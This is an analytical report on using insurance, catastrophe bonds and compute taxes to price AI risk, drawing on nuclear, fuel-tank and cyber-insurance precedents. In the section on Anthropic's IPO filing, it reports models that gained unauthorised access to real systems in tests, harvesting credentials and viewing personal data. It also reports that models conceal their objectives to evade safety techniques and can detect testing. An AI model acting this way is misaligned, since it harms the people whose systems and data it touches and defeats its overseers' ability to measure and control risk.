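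*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should use conditions and discounts instead of exclusions. Its model is cyber insurance, where applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and those with better security pay less. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* describes a similar theory that lower premiums encourage safer systems, and notes that companies may have to bear the risk themselves if insurers withdraw.

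Insurers' withdrawal of AI cover isn't always bad for safety. A large bank that loses its cover for AI mistakes must pay for them itself, so it has more reason to check what its chatbot tells customers. Exclusions do the most damage when the company couldn't pay, because its victims then lose their compensation and nobody outside the company has a financial stake in its precautions.

### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

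On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that covering a catastrophic incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

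Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" either, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies list even remote risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so readers can infer little from "may" about how much cover Anthropic has. But Anthropic's claim about the industry is reasonable. Trout estimates that insurers would cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1 trillion of capital, which also has to pay for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. A disaster as expensive as the coronavirus pandemic would cost 16 times that capital.

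Insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to reimburse others for certain losses without limit) and the rising cost of insuring the company's directors and officers against lawsuits. If ordinary insurers keep excluding AI, business customers will probably ask developers for more of these indemnities. That would move the cost back to the companies that control the models, but those companies could reimburse customers only as far as their own finances allow.

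Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. In theory it could pay a claim much larger than any insurer would cover, but it has already committed the money several times over.

Anthropic's IPO filing contains information an insurer would want. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

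An insurer could respond to such incidents by raising the premium or requiring better isolation of the test environment. The insurer would still depend on the developer's ability to measure the danger, which Anthropic warns may decline. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and they do a growing share of the company's safety research.

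### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let insurers do the job that other proposals give to licensed certifiers. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims. Insurers, rather than the government, would decide which models are safe, using their own specialists or outside testers, and could make cover conditional on fixing a problem. Weil says Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act, the pending bill on licensed certifiers.

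Premiums would depend on training compute, test results and how widely the developer deployed its models. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't evaluate a system, so a developer could save money by making its models easier to inspect. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model.

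This answers part of the objection that AI changes too fast for insurance. However, the developer would usually know about an important change before its insurer, so the policy would have to require prompt notice and penalise failure to give it.

Trout rejects a mandate that is broad, shallow and permissive, meaning that it covers many kinds of harm up to a low limit and lets developers choose almost any insurer. He thinks it could do little good. In the example, $1 billion of cover would raise the saving from the safeguard by only $5 million, to $105 million. Such insurance would also pay for routine accidents that developers could afford and already have commercial reasons to prevent, which is where moral hazard is worst.

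He favours a mandate that would cover only catastrophes, up to a high limit, and would encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, for the few major developers. It would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A developer that paid $200 million to its own captive could take the money back as a dividend in any year without a claim, and nobody outside the company would have judged the risk.

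A single insurer has an advantage in pricing because competition pushes insurers towards the most optimistic estimate of the risk, much as it pushes certifiers towards leniency. Suppose three competing insurers put the annual chance of the accident at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. For $20 billion of cover, they would charge $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. The developer would choose the insurer with the lowest estimate. If the true chance was 1%, the premium would be half what it should be, and so would the developer's reward for reducing the risk.

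A monopoly insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research, since it has no competitors to copy the results. A developer that fails an inspection can't go to another insurer.

The mutual would give developers a direct interest in each other's precautions, as would Friedman's proposal to make rivals pay for a developer's catastrophe. Its main weakness is that it would have too few members to spread a large loss. If five developers each had a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion claim, fair premiums would bring in $1 billion a year, and one claim would use up 20 years of premiums. Members would need to promise extra payments after an accident, or the mutual would have to buy cover from other insurers.

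Developers who own the mutual could also bias its decisions. If insurance were compulsory, a refusal to insure would amount to a ban, and existing developers could use it to keep out a new competitor. They might also agree to be lenient with one another. Overconfident members could easily underprice the risk that the mutual was meant to make them take seriously. Independent directors and a right of appeal would help, though the government would then need some of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

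Trout also finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party responsible for an accident, preferably without requiring proof of fault. The insurer would then know that it will have to pay and which company to inspect. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead let victims collect from any of several companies involved in supplying an AI product. This gives victims more chances of being paid, but it leaves each insurer less certain of what it is insuring.

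### Government reinsurance and government cover

Some proposals would use public money for harm that private insurers can't cover. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) suggests three tiers:

- Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance.
- An industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe.
- The federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against extreme events.

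The pool looks like a mistake because it would spread the cost of routine accidents across developers. These are the accidents that a developer can pay for and is most likely to learn from. Trout's mandate does not cover such losses.

Federal reinsurance raises a different problem, because providing it free would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent accidents. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, up to a total of $100 billion a year, without charging a premium in advance. Weil cites the Act as a precedent and says that Congress could choose another limit for AI. But the price of insuring a building doesn't influence terrorists, whereas charging AI developers is meant to change what they do. If private insurers covered the first $5 billion of the accident and the government covered the rest free of charge, the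 safeguard would save the developer only $125 million a year. Victims would receive more compensation, but the developer would have hardly any more reason to prevent the accident.

The government could charge developers directly. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the state act as insurer of last resort for risks that no company can cover, in return for a compulsory fee based on risk. In the example, a fee for the $30 billion that the developer couldn't pay would start at $300 million a year, and the safeguard would halve it, saving $150 million. The $100 million saved on the developer's own assets would bring the total saving to $250 million, which equals the safeguard's full benefit to society.

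A fee can influence a developer's behavior even when the government could never pay for the harm, because the developer responds to what it pays each year, not to the compensation that might follow. The fee is therefore very similar to a Pigouvian tax and depends just as much on someone's estimate of the danger.

Trout would get the estimate by surveying experts, including the developers' own, to use knowledge that regulators lack. Trout would encourage honest answers by having each expert predict what the others will say, then rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This would fail if the developers' experts agreed on their answers beforehand, or if everyone was wrong for the same reason.

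Governments also face pressure to charge too little for insurance. The American federal flood insurance programme, a kind of precedent that *Reinsuring AI* relies on, charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted for decades. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017, but by 2025 the programme again owed the Treasury more than $20 billion. A few rich AI developers would probably lobby for low premiums at least as effectively as homeowners.

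### Catastrophe bonds priced by a safety index

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil adapt the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company, which would sell bonds to investors and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, or coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the proceeds would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their investment.

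The coupon has to be well above the expected loss to attract investors. Their formula is

coupon = L + m × L

where L is the share of the money that investors expect to lose each year and m is a multiple that rises when a risk is new or hard to model. Hurricane bonds and similar products have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. Reti and Weil guess that L would be 2% for AI and m between 4 and 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%.

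They suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. At those rates, the combined $50 million would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments made the bonds compulsory and investors gained confidence.

Part of each developer's coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Because the bonds have a high price, this incentive would be large relative to the size of the bond. In the example, L would be 1%, so with a multiple of 4 the coupon would be 5%, and the safeguard would reduce it to 2.5%. The safeguard would therefore save the developer $100 million a year on a $4 billion bond, as much as it would save on $20 billion of insurance sold at the expected cost of claims.

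The bonds would start far smaller than that. A developer's share of a $500 million market would be $100 million, and the safeguard would reduce its coupon by $2.5 million a year. The table compares this with the other designs. It assumes each charge tracks the risk perfectly, and most of the cover amounts are invented.

| Design | Cover for one developer | Annual saving from the $200 million safeguard |
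|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $100 million |
| Catastrophe bonds at their starting size | $100 million | $102.5 million |
| Broad, shallow mandate | $1 billion | $105 million |
| Private insurance with free federal reinsurance | $5 billion | $125 million |
| Narrow, deep mandate | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Large catastrophe bond | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Government fee for harm the developer can't pay | $30 billion | $250 million |

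The proposal depends mostly on the index. Reti and Weil compare it to a credit rating, but the comparison is awkward because Weil elsewhere uses credit-rating agencies to show how companies corrupt the people who grade them. They suggest that an industry consortium or a standards body could combine the work of independent testers, though a consortium of developers would be grading its own members. Investors would have a reason to object to inflated scores, and they would have at least some evidence to check because developers would have to publish their risk measurements and accept outside audits.

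The bonds must also define what counts as a catastrophe. They could pay out only after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but the event might not have harmed anyone. The bonds could also pay out when total losses from AI across the industry passed a threshold. This would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones. Reti and Weil lean towards a combination, in which a measurable event freezes the money and a court decides whether to release it.

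Investors may dislike the timing of their losses. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall just as investors lost money on the bonds. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, at some cost. Reti and Weil say that if the bonds didn't sell, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand what would trigger a payout.

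### Pricing, lobbying and weaker regulation

Trout considers three objections to an insurance mandate. The most serious is that nobody can price the risk. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, not the exact probability of a catastrophe, and that it can charge more when evidence is limited. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses.

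But satellites fail often enough that an insurer that undercharged for launches would find out within a few years. An insurer that undercharged for a 1% annual chance of catastrophe would most likely make a profit for decades, and its managers could collect their bonuses and retire before anyone discovered the error. Even so, an insurer has more reason to be cautious than the developer does, and a premium based on a bad estimate may be better than no premium if it makes risk somewhat expensive.

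Policy limits are another source of error, because premiums don't reflect harm above the limit. An insurer with a $20 billion limit would lose the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $16 trillion pandemic. If a model had a 0.01% annual chance of causing that pandemic, the fair annual premium would include $2 million for it, but the expected annual harm would be $1.6 billion. Weil accepts that premiums will barely reflect such risks, and would keep public oversight of them. He also argues that precautions such as better containment and security against theft prevent both insurable and uninsurable harm. This is probably true of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but an insurer that mostly paid claims for bad chatbot advice would learn much less about pandemics.

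Insurers may use their political influence to support safety laws that prevent accidents, but they have as much reason to support laws that reduce victims' claims. Malpractice insurers campaigned for the caps on damages that Zabinski and Black later linked to more injuries in hospitals. An AI insurer could save more money by persuading a legislature to limit developers' liability than by inspecting their models. An insurance mandate should therefore leave liability law unchanged. Otherwise, the insurers it creates may weaken the threat of liability that makes their policies useful.

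The remaining objection is that insurance would crowd out direct rules, because legislators who had required developers to buy cover might think they had dealt with the problem. Insurance would be a poor substitute, since an insurer can cancel a policy but only the government can reliably stop a company from running a dangerous model on its own computers. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Regulators could then use what insurers learned from their inspections to write better rules, especially for dangers that premiums don't reflect.

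## What insurers did to safety in nuclear power, fuel storage and cybersecurity

Trout's main precedent for AI insurance is nuclear power, where one company can do far more damage than it could pay for. Since 1957, American reactor owners have had to carry insurance against harm to the public, which provides a long record to judge. Insurers of fuel tanks and computer networks have shorter records, with opposite results for safety.

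### How American nuclear insurance works

In the 1950s most American utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, which they could not get. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act makes reactor owners buy insurance and limits what they can owe the public after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. (The commission is the federal agency that licenses reactors.) Victims would be paid in three steps:

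1. Each site has $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability at about $16.3 billion. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to provide more money. The law doesn't specify where that money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

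Suppose an accident did $10 billion of damage. The plant's own policy would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners across the country would pay the rest, at $100 million per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might wait four years for the last of the money. If five AI developers set up a similar scheme, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners together promise.

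The private layer has worked well as a way of compensating people. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They spent about $71 million on claims and litigation, roughly half of the cover then available, though the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

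### Inspections and premiums

A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells all the private liability cover for US nuclear plants. The average premium for a one-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. ANI's engineers inspect plants and recommend ways to make accidents rarer and less damaging. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the inspections as a way to protect the pool's member companies and collect information for setting premiums. ANI uses the findings to help set an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium.

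Trout notes that these ratings agree fairly well with the commission's reports and with the industry's own safety index. So insurers can apparently tell a safe plant from an unsafe one, but the agreement also means their ratings may add little to what the regulator already knows.

Trout also credits the insurers with foresight. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A government study had put it at once in 20,000 years, and accident records later showed that the insurers' figure was closer. But a premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers presumably expected such damage less often than their premiums implied. They may have been right partly because they charged extra for a risk they didn't understand. That would still be useful in AI, where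 overconfidence is one of the problems insurance is supposed to correct.

Nuclear insurers have never had to pay for a true catastrophe, and the policy limit would cap their losses if one happened. The maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is not much higher than in 1957, after adjusting for inflation. But ANI has been passing less of its risk to other insurers, which suggests growing confidence.

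Much of the information about ANI comes from the pool itself. Its experts contributed significantly to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress on whether to keep the system.

### Who made reactors safer

Insurers had covered reactors for two decades before the Three Mile Island accident and did not prevent it. Trout concedes this point to sceptics, though nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without insurers.

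Safety improved greatly after the accident. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers a good part of the credit. But regulators also became stricter after the accident, and the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to insure the plants themselves.

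INPO gives each operator a report card and relies mainly on peer pressure. It also has power through NEIL, because an operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections influence the premium. The commission requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise the reactor and clean up after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. An operator that left INPO would therefore struggle to keep its reactors running.

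The mutual's members have a financial stake in each other's conduct. NEIL can demand ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*, though it has never done so. Members must have a good credit rating or post collateral, so they can't easily avoid paying by going bankrupt.

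Both organisations depend on the regulator. In one case INPO forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the commission. A higher liability premium is a much weaker threat than action by the regulator. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns almost $1 million a day. If a bad inspection doubled its $1.1 million premium, the owner would lose about as much as it would from one day's shutdown, and the regulator can keep a reactor shut for months.

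The regulator and INPO therefore probably deserve more credit than ANI. NEIL's effect is harder to judge because it began at about the same time as the other reforms and works closely with INPO.

The timing of the nuclear industry's efforts to police itself also counts against Friedman's proposal to make AI developers pay for each other's catastrophes. Reactor owners have shared liability for large accidents since a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, but Trout points out that they formed neither INPO nor the mutual until after Three Mile Island. It apparently took an accident that turned the public against the whole industry, not just the risk of a shared bill, to make them monitor each other.

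Insurers may also focus on the wrong dangers. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that the insurance pools originally existed to pay for a major accident, but that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation had become a more realistic source of losses. ANI's inspections cover this exposure. Reducing it is worthwhile, but an AI insurer with the same incentives could spend most of its effort on routine claims rather than major accidents.

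### The cap as a subsidy

The main criticism of the Price-Anderson Act is that its cap on liability is a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, reactor owners would pay $16.3 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $83.7 billion. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap would save the industry, on average, about $840,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it would save about $8.4 million. The damage and probabilities in this example are invented. The subsidy doesn't appear in any budget, and its size depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

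Defenders of the Act can reply that a utility with $5 billion of assets could not have paid $100 billion. Without the Act, victims of an accident would have shared the $5 billion, and other reactor owners would have owed them nothing. Victims of a large accident may well be better off with the cap and the shared layer than with neither.

This is a good answer about compensation, but it doesn't address how the cap affects the number of reactors companies build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the cap encouraged private investment in nuclear power. It did so by relieving investors of a cost, as a subsidy does. The shared layer also weakens the incentive to be careful. In the $10 billion accident, an owner with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the shared bill, even if its own carelessness caused the accident. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably the greater deterrent.

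A similar cap would serve the public worse in AI than in nuclear power. Alphabet could probably pay for $125 billion of damage, so a $16 billion limit would deny victims of damage on that scale most of the compensation they could otherwise collect. Legislators could copy the compulsory insurance and the shared layer without the cap.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from filling stations. Underground fuel tanks rust and leak, and the fuel can poison drinking water. In the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that met this requirement for them. An owner typically paid $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new or about to fail, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost.

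By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states between 1990 and 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

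Private insurers based fuel tank premiums on risk. One large insurer's annual premiums in 2004 ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10% to 20% to the premium. Double walls cost about $3,000 extra but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, measured in present value at the time of purchase. Some insurers refused to cover the oldest steel tanks.

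Leaks became rarer everywhere as owners prepared for stricter federal standards on tanks, but they fell most in Michigan:

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

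About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from filling stations that stayed open throughout and retired more of their old tanks. The other half came from stations that closed. Stations closed at about the same rate in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks.

Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the stricter federal standards might have helped it most even without private insurance. This explains some of the gap in absolute numbers, but Michigan's leaks also fell by a larger percentage than those in Illinois. If the percentages had been the same, Michigan's later rate would have been 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. It seems unlikely that much of the difference came from privately insured owners hiding more leaks to avoid higher premiums, because hiding a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally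 test the ground before they purchase a site.

Still, the study covers a change in only one state. It also compares insurance that rewards safety with insurance that doesn't, so it cannot show whether a privately insured owner takes more care than an uninsured one who has to pay for leaks. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that uninsured small owners would take too little care because they are judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages), and that owners may also ignore rules about managing the risk.

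The state funds were also supposed to require owners to meet federal standards, but they often paid for leaks even when owners hadn't. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that owners and state legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and that refusing it would have left the pollution in the ground. A government that insured AI catastrophes would find it at least as hard to refuse to pay victims when the developer had broken the rules.

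Studies of pollution insurance in China have had conflicting results. Chen and co-authors (2022) found that companies' environmental performance got worse after they bought cover, as moral hazard would predict. Shi and co-authors (2023) found that insurance reduced pollution. Requiring companies to buy insurance may therefore not have the same effect elsewhere as it had in Michigan.

### Why cyber insurers learned so little

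Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so spending more on security saves the company little or nothing on premiums, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). This weakens the argument of some advocates of AI insurance, who cite cyber insurance as a model because they believe companies with better security pay less.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope, which did not come true, was that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Since policies usually last a year, insurers could also update their requirements faster than a government could change its rules. Weil and Trout make much the same case for AI.

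Schwarcz and Wolff blame three problems for the failure. The first is poor data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved, so past claims did not predict future ones well.

The second is that insurers struggled to check their clients' defences. They relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A proper technical inspection would have found the gap, but inspections cost money, and insurers were competing for customers in a growing market.

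The third is the danger that many claims could arrive at once, because so many companies rely on the same software and cloud services. Many cyber insurers therefore exclude some catastrophic attacks, such as those by foreign states, and strictly limit how much cover they sell. Insurers also fear many simultaneous claims with AI.

Lawyers made the shortage of data worse. A company that suffers an attack usually hires investigators, and customers who sue may be able to obtain the investigators' report. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the company has a better chance of keeping the findings secret. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Lawyers also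 frequently refused to give insurers anything in writing, because sharing it might make it available to people suing the company.

Insurers helped create this arrangement. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens when an insured company discovers an attack. The company calls a hotline, typically run by a law firm, and the firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. The insurer saves money if the lawyers keep damages low, but it may never learn which missing precaution let the attackers in. The two papers share three researchers and rely on the same kind of evidence, so neither independently confirms the other. The incentive they describe is still clear, and an AI developer's lawyers would face it after any serious incident.

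### Trout's defence of cyber insurance

Trout replies that insurers have begun to overcome their lack of information. Many now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. They have also agreed on some defences to require of clients, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Trout adds that AI should be easier to inspect than a nuclear plant, because testers can attack a live model cheaply but can't cause a meltdown to study a reactor. However, models can often detect that they are being tested, which can make the results less reliable.

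Cyber insurance has also been profitable. The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as evidence that they had priced large attacks fairly well. Cyber insurers' results weaken as evidence because they would not include claims under property policies, which the drug company Merck used to claim $1.4 billion of its NotPetya losses.

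Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, were a harder test for insurers. Claims rose so sharply around 2020 that insurers had to raise premiums quickly. Trout blames the coronavirus pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, and say insurers had not anticipated it. Losses and premiums soon returned to their earlier levels.

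But this mainly shows that insurers can protect themselves. If premiums match total claims, an insurer makes money whether its clients are secure or not, and Trout concedes that profits are weak evidence of how well insurers price each client's risk. Woods and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that cyber insurance has done little to prevent attacks. The newer scanning and security requirements may do better, but Trout does not show that they have reduced the number of attacks.

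Trout's better argument is that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity. In the invented example, a developer with $20 billion of assets keeps running a harmful system because it earns $300 million a year and expects to pay only $200 million in damages. A $20 billion insurance policy would cost it another $200 million a year. The system would then lose money, so the developer would shut it down, even if the insurer didn't know how carefully the developer ran it. But a flat premium would still give the developer no extra reason to buy the $200 million safeguard.

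### Risks that insurers had not imagined

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks did about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged very high prices to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover than before.

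Many banks lend only to insured borrowers, so the loss of cover stopped major construction projects and disrupted aviation, according to Trout. The government had to provide subsidised cover. Insurers had gone from charging nothing for the risk to charging more than many customers could pay, and the price did little to encourage sensible precautions in either case.

Insurers that had planned for a pandemic coped better than those that had not. Life insurers had modeled epidemic deaths, and some regulators had made them hold capital for an epidemic, so they coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

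Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes competently when they know they are covering them and fail when the risk never occurred to them. This is somewhat circular, since a risk tends to count as unimagined only after insurers have got it wrong. Nuclear and cyber insurers also limited or excluded the worst losses, so a catastrophe has never fully tested their prices. Trout suggests making insurers work through AI disaster scenarios, as the federal terrorism insurance programme already does for attacks. This is sound advice, because most business policies today neither include nor exclude AI, which puts insurers in a position similar to theirs on terrorism before 2001. Such exercises cost little and might prevent a sudden withdrawal of cover after the first large loss.

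### What an insurer needs to improve safety

Michigan's insurers succeeded because they could easily observe what made a tank dangerous. Age and material predict rust, and the discount for new double-walled tanks rewarded owners for preventing leaks. The nearest equivalents in AI are containment, security against theft and limits on who can use a model. An insurer can inspect all three, but nobody can yet check a model's intentions as reliably as a tank's walls. AI insurers should therefore base their discounts on controls around the model and give less weight to its behavior in tests.

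AI insurers would also need to know the facts after something goes wrong. Owners of fuel tanks had to report leaks within a day, while victims of cyberattacks could avoid writing down the cause. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the investigation itself confidential but requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. An AI insurance law could apply the same rule to AI escapes and other near misses, and require that the evidence be shared with every insurer. Otherwise developers and insurers would both have reason to spend money on lawyers instead of on preventing the next incident.

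Insurers are also better able to improve safety when clients can't find cheaper cover that ignores risk. Tank owners in Illinois had no reason to pay a private insurer while the state offered cover for a flat fee. Reactor owners can buy liability cover from only one pool, so they can't switch to an insurer with more lenient inspections.

Finally, claims must be frequent enough to show insurers when a price is wrong. The three states had thousands of leaks a year in the early 1990s. Chatbot errors and AI-assisted fraud may also be frequent enough, and insurers could plausibly make them rarer with little help from government. For catastrophes, AI insurers would be much more like ANI, which has so few accidents to learn from that it has had to rely on inspections. A federal agency also inspects the plants that ANI's engineers visit, and it can shut them down. AI does not yet have a regulator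 like that.

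## Putting a price on computing power

Computing power is much easier to measure than danger, so a government could charge for it in the hope of making riskier AI development more expensive. Governments have priced pollution for decades, often with good results, but computing is less like pollution than it first appears.

### Four designs and their aims

A tax on training compute charges a developer for each operation used to train a model. The tax on a model trained with 10^26 operations would be ten times the tax on one trained with 10^25. Many supporters want the tax to slow automation. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) quotes the Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson, who calls it a "sensible policy lever" for that purpose.

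A token tax is a tax on using an AI model rather than building one. A token is a small piece of text, such as a word, that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge at the point of sale, such as 10 cents on $1 of tokens, with an exemption for sales to other businesses. The money would help replace the income taxes that governments would lose if AI took people's jobs.

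Tradable permits limit the total amount of computing and let companies buy and sell shares of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits for the computing that companies use to run their models. The goal is to cut energy use and help universities and small companies compete.

Finally, a government could tax computing and return the money to developers, with larger refunds for the safer ones.

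| Design | What it measures | Who pays | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on training compute | Operations used in training | Developers | Slower automation, revenue |
| Token tax | Tokens sold, or their price | Developers, who would probably pass it on to customers | Revenue, jobs |
| Tradable permits | Operations used to run models | Companies that exceed their allowance | Energy use, competition |
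| Tax refunded to safer firms | Operations, and evidence of safety | Developers that are less safe than their rivals | Safety |

Most of the American proposals made in 2026 have purposes other than safety. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists these as raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and limiting corporate power.

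The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill, would tax AI tokens and set up an agency to protect work. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. A safety tax, by contrast, would rise when models became more dangerous, which could happen while unemployment was falling.

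Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use, digital advertising and excess profits to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it in September. Becker (2026) reports in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* that Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centres. Virginia has approved a tax that Faivre and Cen believe is the first in the US tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

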